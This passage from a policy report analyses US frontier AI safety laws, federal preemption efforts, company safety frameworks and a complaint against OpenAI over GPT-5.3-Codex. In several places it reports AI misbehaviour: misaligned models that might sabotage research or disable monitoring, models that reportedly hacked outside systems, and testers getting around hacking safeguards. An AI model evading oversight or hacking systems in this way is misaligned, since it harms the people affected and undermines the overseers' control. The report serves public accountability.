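Hochul said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. A company can write one framework and one transparency report for both states, and have one team check its compliance. Cooley considers this feasible. Staff can then spend time on testing that they would have spent reconciling two definitions of catastrophe.

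Matching laws in two big states can also set a rule for the whole country. Companies generally offer the same model in every state and publish their frameworks online, so a user in Texas benefits from a safeguard that California and New York make binding. Two attorneys general can now enforce the same promise, so if one lacks the staff or interest to sue, the other still can. A shared text weakens the complaint from the White House and many companies that states are creating a patchwork of conflicting rules.

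New York's additions do not force a company to break California's law or build its models differently. A company that prepares its incident reports within New York's 72-hour deadline can also send them to California and meet both deadlines. The ownership statement is an extra form. Mondaq describes New York's law as "another unique state standard" because of differences such as the 72-hour deadline, but that description makes the differences sound more burdensome than they are.

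The case against the rewriting is that New York gave up its strongest provisions for this convenience. The ban on unreasonably risky releases would have been the only rule in either state to make a dangerous release illegal in itself. Under the amended act, as under SB 53, a company with a weak framework can legally release a dangerous model. New York also dropped the requirement for replicable test records, which would have let an investigator check a suspicious result without relying on the company's summary.

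The rewriting is hardest to defend because New York deleted the "unreasonable risk" standard while creating a regulator that could have made it workable. An office with technical staff could have gradually defined the term through rules on which tests to run and which results should stop a release. Good tests did not yet exist for every danger, and the first rules might have been poor, but the legislature could have delayed the ban for a few years rather than abandoning it.

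Uniformity also doesn't explain why New York had to adopt the weaker rules. If companies can't easily offer a separate model in each state, a stricter New York law would have set the national standard just as well. Matching California was politically safer, since SB 53 had already won Newsom's signature and Anthropic's support, while companies had reason to fight a ban on releases. The sponsors still welcomed the law when Hochul signed it. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) calls it a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms".

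Some of the original provisions were flawed. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, objected that a developer would have had to assess the risks of every smaller model distilled from its own. That is impossible for a developer that publishes its weights and doesn't know who will use them. A narrower rule could have covered only the models that a company distills itself, but the amendments removed the distillation clause. As a result, a cheap model with nearly the abilities of a frontier model can now fall outside the act.

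### The new office's first year

Hochul announced the office in her State of the State address on January 13, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). Its full name is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and it is meant to oversee digital safety more broadly, including the state's rules on social media and chatbots. It will start with large frontier developers, according to a statement from the governor's office in EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*.

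DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September, about three months before the law was to take effect. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Marc Gilman would be deputy director and oversee the law's rollout. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His background suits him to checking filings and writing rules, but the office will need staff with different expertise to judge the quality of a company's biological tests.

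The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The department's guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries of internal-use risk, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports. The act lets a company propose another reasonable schedule, subject to the office's approval.

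Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17. The unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in James's office and draft policy proposals. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it and was still hiring the rest of the team.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The act allows the office to pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. If the office did this promptly, California officials could learn of an incident more than a week before California's own reporting deadline.

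Hochul has suggested going further. In September she raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, which SB 1047 would have required in 2024. On November 24 she said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

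## December 2025 to late 2026: federal efforts to displace the state laws

On December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered excessive. Over the next year the administration opposed state laws in court and in letters to legislators, members of Congress drafted bills to override them, and Trump obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies. By early December 2026, none of this had displaced a state frontier law. SB 53 remained in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

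### The December 2025 order

In the order, which appears as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that 50 different sets of state rules would hold American companies back in a race with foreign adversaries. It gave federal agencies these tasks:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
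- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that may compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce also had to make states with such laws ineligible for part of the money left in a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to start considering a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
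- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The order could not cancel a state statute by itself. Federal law overrides state law, but a president can make binding rules only with power from the Constitution or an act of Congress. Congress has not authorized the president to strike down state AI laws. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts set aside a state procedural rule, even to honor an international court's judgment. Under *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), agencies likewise can override state law only within the authority Congress has given them. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and would struggle to show that this includes how a company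 tests whether a model can help with pathogens.

The administration's best precedent is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), where the Supreme Court struck down a California disclosure law because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. The law required insurers to publish details of policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, but the president had negotiated agreements with foreign governments for handling claims on such policies. Government lawyers could argue that AI policy is also foreign policy, since the order describes a race with adversaries. But no international agreement conflicts with SB 53, and the Court in *Medellín* treated *Garamendi* as a narrow exception for settling claims that involve foreign governments or citizens.

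The order's threats could still influence a state that expected to win in court. A legislature might drop a bill rather than risk its broadband money, although the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018) that a president can't withhold grants from cities without authority from Congress. Political pressure takes even less effort. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with duties much like SB 53's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. New York, Connecticut and Illinois, all with Democratic governors, enacted their laws despite the federal pressure.

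The FTC moved more slowly than the order required. On July 1 it voted to seek comment on a draft statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as overridden wherever they conflict with federal regulation. The statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### The bills in Congress

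Congress can override state AI laws, which the president cannot do alone, but it has not agreed on how to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House tried again on March 20, 2026, with an outline for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

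On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a House draft that would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years. It would also have required large frontier developers to write risk plans and report serious incidents to a federal center (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the block, warning that companies would use it in court to attack other state laws.

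Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It uses the states' 10^26 compute threshold but would require much more than their laws do. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a new Commerce Department official who would set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

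The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state frontier law gives to an official. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals, and a company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day.

In exchange, states would lose control of public disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act as targets. The wording of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) may not cover them, because it bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that a duty in force since January 2026 is not new. A court would have to decide whether "new" means created after the federal act or additional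 to its requirements.

The clause has no end date, unlike the June draft's three-year freeze. It would leave states their general consumer-protection laws, so California could still bring a suit like the one it filed against OpenAI in November. State attorneys general could also choose to enforce the federal duties. Whistleblower protection is not among the three subjects, so Connecticut's section on frontier developers would probably survive. SB 53's whistleblower rules might too, but employees could no longer claim protection for reporting violations of SB 53 duties that the federal act had displaced.

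The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In the November elections Democrats won both chambers, and on November 19 Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July bill expires with the current Congress in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

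### The voluntary federal measures

The administration also began seeking safety measures from AI companies. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. That alarmed officials and helped change the White House's position, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

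On June 2 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", so the definition depends on capability rather than training compute. Agencies had until August 1 to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory license. The order does not override any state law, and it covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control.

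The second measure followed the summer's disclosures that AI agents had broken into outside systems. On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The accord calls for internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

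As written, the audit goes further than anything SB 53 requires. But the accord has no penalties, and it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories suggested that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, but Congress had not done so by December.

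State law may give the accord more force. If a large frontier developer copies the accord's audit promise into its frontier AI framework, SB 53 requires the company to keep that promise. If the company falsely tells the public that an auditor has approved its controls against catastrophic risk, it could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

### Whether the state laws could survive in court

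No reported lawsuit had challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act by early December 2026. The closest case concerns AB 2013, California's law on training-data disclosure, which xAI challenged on December 29, 2025. The trial court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the frontier laws.

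xAI's main argument is that AB 2013 unlawfully compels it to speak. The result depends heavily on which test the judges apply. California wants "rational basis" review, which a reasonable law usually passes. The trial court chose a stricter intermediate test. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

The states' best precedent is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no fee" to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under that decision, a state may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the rule reasonably serves to prevent deception and isn't unduly burdensome. A model's release date and its score on a test fit the description "purely factual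 and uncontroversial" fairly well.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are more troubling for SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to requiring companies to report whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. Both laws required companies to give opinions on contested subjects. SB 53 also requires judgments, such as when a capability becomes dangerous, and a company could argue that its framework is neither purely factual nor an advertisement.

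California can argue persuasively that both decisions concerned how companies deal with other people's lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns whether a product could help someone kill dozens of people, and lets each company give its own answer. Preventing mass deaths would count as a compelling interest even under strict scrutiny, but the state would have more difficulty showing that it needed to make companies publish their assessments when it could collect them confidentially. SB 53's publication requirements are therefore more vulnerable to this objection than its requirement to report incidents to Cal OES. This is still the strongest constitutional objection, and the Ninth Circuit could reinforce it.

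xAI also argues that AB 2013 destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague. The first claim would be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets.

The objection about interstate commerce is weaker. In his order, Trump complains that some state laws regulate beyond state borders, and SB 53 does affect models that people use everywhere. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that large effects in other states do not by themselves make a state law invalid. It upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

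A company could still invoke *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Such a burden would be hard to prove when the law requires documents that the leading developers already published voluntarily. SB 53 also treats developers in California and Texas alike.

Federal law also overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. Congress has passed no law on frontier models' catastrophic risks for SB 53 to obstruct, so this objection would become serious only if a bill like the FRONTIER Act passed. An FTC policy statement would be a weak basis for it, because in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim that its labeling rules overrode state lawsuits. The FTC's theory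 also concerns laws that change what models tell users, while SB 53 regulates what companies disclose about their models.

The litigation over Colorado's AI law shows how a challenge can succeed without a ruling. After xAI sued, the Justice Department joined the case against the law's rules on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). Colorado replaced the law before any court had decided whether it was valid, so the case set no precedent against disclosure laws. The lawsuit was only part of the pressure, since Governor Polis had signed the original law with reservations and the legislature had already postponed it once. Still, the case showed other companies that a lawsuit could delay a law while its opponents lobbied the legislature.

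### How SB 53 makes room for a federal rule

SB 53 lets Cal OES adopt a regulation accepting a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to the state.

A developer that wants to use the federal standard must tell Cal OES. From then on, it meets the state's reporting duty by meeting the federal one, and failing to meet the federal standard violates SB 53. For example, if a federal agency issued voluntary guidance that asked for reports within ten days, a developer that chose to use it would be bound by that deadline in California. The drawback for the state is that it might learn of an incident only if federal officials passed on the report.

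The clause covers nothing else, so the company would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports. The clause had no obvious use in December 2026, because neither the June order nor the September accord sets a standard for reporting incidents. The FRONTIER Act would create one, but the July version would also block California's own rule, leaving the clause largely unnecessary. The clause would matter more under Trahan's floor, where a stronger California rule could stay in force alongside the federal one.

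### One national rule or many state laws

The best case for a single national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state lines and the federal government is better equipped to handle them. It can use classified information about weapons and hacking, and could halt a dangerous model nationwide. A national law would also give voters in the other 46 states a say in rules that now come from a few legislatures. Companies would have one set of definitions and one regulator to report to. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued at a December 1 debate that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

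That last point is a weak objection to the frontier laws, which place few duties on small companies and are already similar from state to state. Schruers's association also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general and is almost no help in working out what a few companies spend on publishing safety plans.

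The best argument for the states is that Congress has had years to act and has produced no binding safety rules for frontier models. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, said in the same debate that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk come from the states. Fiefia accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks but opposed a three-year freeze on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

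The argument for national rules is persuasive when a strong federal law is ready to replace the state laws. It is a poor reason to remove the state laws first, because companies would again be bound only by promises they could break without penalty. The 2025 moratorium was therefore a bad deal for public safety, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act was a much better one. The Act's permanent limits on state law would still be a problem if a later administration enforced it weakly or if its definitions no longer fit the technology.

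Trahan's floor would reduce that danger, but companies would lose much of the uniformity they want. Courts would also have to decide whether a state law protected the public more than the federal one, which could be difficult. A 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one, but a state might combine it with a narrower definition of an incident.

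## January to June 2026: the first published frameworks and the first complaint

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, three weeks after President Trump's order against state AI laws. It required large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document to comply and kept an older safety policy. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking a promise in its older policy, the first public allegation that a company had violated the law.

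### One document for the law, another for the company

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sets tiers for how capable a model is in each area. Anthropic said this document would serve as its framework under the law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

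OpenAI published a similar document on May 28, 2026, nearly five months after the law took effect. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, including through practices that the law does not require.

There is a good reason to write a separate legal document. The Preparedness Framework deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while catastrophic risk under SB 53 starts at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI used the lower figures in its new framework, so the law led it to address much smaller disasters. But with two documents, a company can also choose which of its promises the state can enforce. OpenAI's two texts differ on all four of the points that matter most:

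| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, the last partly exploratory |
| Outside evaluation | OpenAI will use outside evaluators if it decides a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
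| Internal use | Safeguards against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use, if the model is High for hacking | Covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that they evade oversight |
| When a model reaches the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but no promise to halt development |

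The two documents define the top level for hacking in almost the same words. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI would break its promise in the Preparedness Framework if it kept developing such a model before specifying the safeguards, but it might still comply with the newer document, which lets OpenAI judge how much risk is acceptable.

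A court would probably start from the newer document, because OpenAI has named it as the framework the law requires. The attorney general could reply that OpenAI wrote in the same document that the two texts "together describe OpenAI's practices". That argument might succeed, but the attorney general would not need it if OpenAI had put all its promises in one place.

### How the five companies compare

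In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, compared nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta came fourth.

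The letter grades are hard to check because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. The panel included the president of Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel had publicly criticized OpenAI in February. The index's comments on each company are more useful because readers can compare them with the published frameworks.

The index recommended, in similar terms, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta replace general descriptions of dangerous abilities with measurable thresholds. "Meaningful assistance to novices" is the kind of threshold it criticized. A measurable version might specify how much more often novices succeed at a laboratory task with the model's help. Without such a number, two honest evaluators can look at the same results and disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

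Anthropic had promised outside audits, while the index found that Google DeepMind and Meta still needed to arrange them. The index also described OpenAI's outside testing as strong, but OpenAI promises little of that testing in its legal framework, so it could cut back considerably without breaking the framework.

Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover internal use. The index urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used within the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 requires summaries of internal-use risk without specifying which facts they must contain. The paper suggests asking how long models work without human direction and what share of the changes to a company's training systems a human expert reviews. A company could give the most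 sensitive answers only to regulators.

The companies differ most in what happens after a model crosses a threshold. According to the index, xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that top executives wanted. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but the company's leadership can overrule the group.

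### What companies leave out when they revise

A grade describes a framework at one moment, and companies revise their frameworks often. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much companies tell readers about the changes. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, who must act, what triggers the duty or how firmly the company is bound. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

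For 64 percent of material changes, a reader would not learn from the company's announcement what had changed. The share falls to 30 percent if the company only has to mention the commitment, or the general kind of commitment, and not explain the change. For example, if a company dropped its promise to use outside testers and announced only that it had "updated its approach to external testing", the announcement would meet the looser standard but not the stricter one.

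Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened them. Nine times, a company replaced a file with an altered version without giving it a new label. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

These figures need some caution because an AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no second person coded the texts independently. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another, which raises the share of weakenings. Because several of the revisions came before SB 53, the study can't show whether the law made companies more open.

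It does reveal a gap in SB 53, which requires a company to justify a material change to its framework but not to list what it changed. A company could write that it had revised its tests "to reflect advances in evaluation science" without saying which tests it had dropped. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every changed commitment, which would take a company very little work because its own staff made the changes.

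The public can check changes to Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy more easily than changes to the framework that binds the company under SB 53. Since version 2.2 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with each revision, so readers can see every altered word. For the SB 53 framework, it publishes a list of changes but has withdrawn the three earlier versions from its website.

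### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all of OpenAI's three hacking tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the company delayed full access for outside software developers and reserved some sensitive uses for vetted security professionals.

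Those limits protect against people who misuse the model, but the complaint concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills could sabotage research or disable monitoring while working inside OpenAI. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for a model rated High for hacking if OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale.

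The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place. As Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported, OpenAI replied that it needed them only when High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. This means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. Because SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, the two readings lead to opposite legal results:

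| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High hacking ability | High hacking ability and long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex trigger them? | Yes, because OpenAI treated it as High | No, because OpenAI found no long-range autonomy |
| Did OpenAI have to apply them to large-scale internal use? | Yes | No |
| Did OpenAI break the law? | Yes, if it lacked the safeguards, even if the model did no harm | No |

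The disputed requirement applies to internal use, though much of the argument was about the model's release. OpenAI could therefore have begun violating the requirement before February 5, and could have violated it without ever releasing the model.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework's text. The words "in conjunction with" appear in a column that explains the risks of a model with High hacking ability. The reading also makes practical sense, since a model that can break into a computer but can't follow a long plan is less likely to escape control. OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous ability as one possible argument that a misaligned model would be safe.

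The Midas Project's reading still fits the text better. The column that lists the required safeguards does not mention autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it will require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any tracked area. If the hacking requirement also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that rule. And if OpenAI wanted to rely on the model's lack of autonomy, the framework allows it to make that case in a formal report that its Safety Advisory Group reviews.

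An outside post had reached much the same view soon after OpenAI published the framework in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that High hacking ability would "probably" trigger safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use. The "probably" suggests the text was not perfectly clear even then. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that it did not look ambiguous to him.

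The Midas Project argued that OpenAI would in any case have trouble showing that it had met the requirement. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use.

Even on OpenAI's own reading, its case depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The outside evidence in the system card was mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in one set of multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks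 of autonomous work.

OpenAI assumed the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no good way to measure it. The second assumption may have been correct, but it was less cautious than the first and spared the company extra work.

A sincere misreading would not fully protect OpenAI. SB 53's good-faith exception covers a company's statements about its risks and its compliance, but not a failure to follow its framework. A court might hold unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, but it might also hesitate to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule.

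OpenAI could also have argued that the Preparedness Framework was not its legal framework, since it published the Frontier Governance Framework only in May. In its reported response, it instead defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 it had apparently taken no public action on the complaint, and its November lawsuit against OpenAI concerned the summer's hack. The office may have investigated privately, or decided that the case was too weak or too minor to pursue. Without a public explanation, other companies have no official guidance on how to interpret their own ambiguous promises and can choose the least demanding interpretation.

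The case shows that disclosure can help outsiders detect a possible violation, because the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published promise with a published account of what the company had done. OpenAI was also unusually frank in the system card, reporting, for example, that British government testers had needed only about ten hours to find a general way around its safeguards against hacking requests. But its frankness about its monitoring gave its critics their best evidence. If the state punishes companies for admissions like this one but not for vagueness, they have a reason to admit less.

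A company can also avoid future complaints by committing to less in its framework. OpenAI's new framework contains no specific requirement for misalignment safeguards when a model reaches the equivalent level of hacking ability. In July, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. A complaint would have had stronger factual support than in February but a weaker legal basis, because OpenAI had since named a different document as its framework under SB 53.

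### The retreat from promises to pause

A promise to pause is the most demanding commitment in a safety framework. The company agrees to stop developing or releasing a model that becomes too dangerous, even if its competitors carry on. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises, some by making them depend on what competitors do. It asked Anthropic in particular to reverse the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

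The companies have a serious argument for making such promises conditional. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. An unconditional promise that a company would abandon under pressure is also worth little. But if every company waits for the others, none will stop, even after crossing a threshold meant to signal danger. The argument is therefore a better reason for governments to require all developers to pause under the same conditions than to leave each company free to decide.

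Competition is a more likely cause of this retreat than SB 53, and some of the companies cite competition themselves. OpenAI added its clause about less careful rivals in April 2025, before legislators had written the requirement to publish a framework into the bill, so SB 53 did not start the retreat.

The law does give companies a reason to keep such promises out of the document the state can enforce. OpenAI's two frameworks fit that pattern, since its strongest promise, to halt development, appears only in the older one, which the state would have more difficulty enforcing. The difference is weak evidence of a deliberate choice, because SB 53 never required such a promise and a lawyer drafting a compliance document may have included only what the law required.

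SB 53 has also done less to expose the retreat than its supporters hoped. In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that the law ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". But the law requires a company to justify changes only to its SB 53 framework, and Anthropic had classed its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so it could weaken its promise to pause without having to give California an explanation. Outsiders learned of the change because Anthropic chose to publish its revisions.

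The ban on misleading statements offers some protection, because a company could violate it by continuing to advertise a promise to pause after deciding to ignore that promise. But a company can openly withdraw the promise without violating the ban.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said preliminary evidence suggested that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking, which could trigger its promise to halt work. OpenAI said it had begun monitoring Astra for risky behavior, including during training and testing, and would have government agencies and safety organizations test the model. Under the Preparedness Framework, a halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. Because OpenAI writes that standard and judges whether it has met it, outsiders would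 struggle to show that the company had resumed work too early.

California could prevent companies from splitting their promises between binding frameworks and voluntary policies by treating every policy they publish on catastrophic risk as part of the binding framework. Some companies would probably respond by withdrawing their voluntary policies, and the public would lose the more ambitious document. Companies would be less likely to do so if the state instead required them to keep old versions online and list each changed commitment. They could still drop promises from their legal frameworks, but readers would not have to find the changes themselves.

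## July 2026: Illinois requires yearly independent audits

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had described its monitoring in a system card. Illinois became the first state to require an outside check of records that companies don't publish when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to report whether the developer has followed its own frontier AI framework and the Act's disclosure rules.

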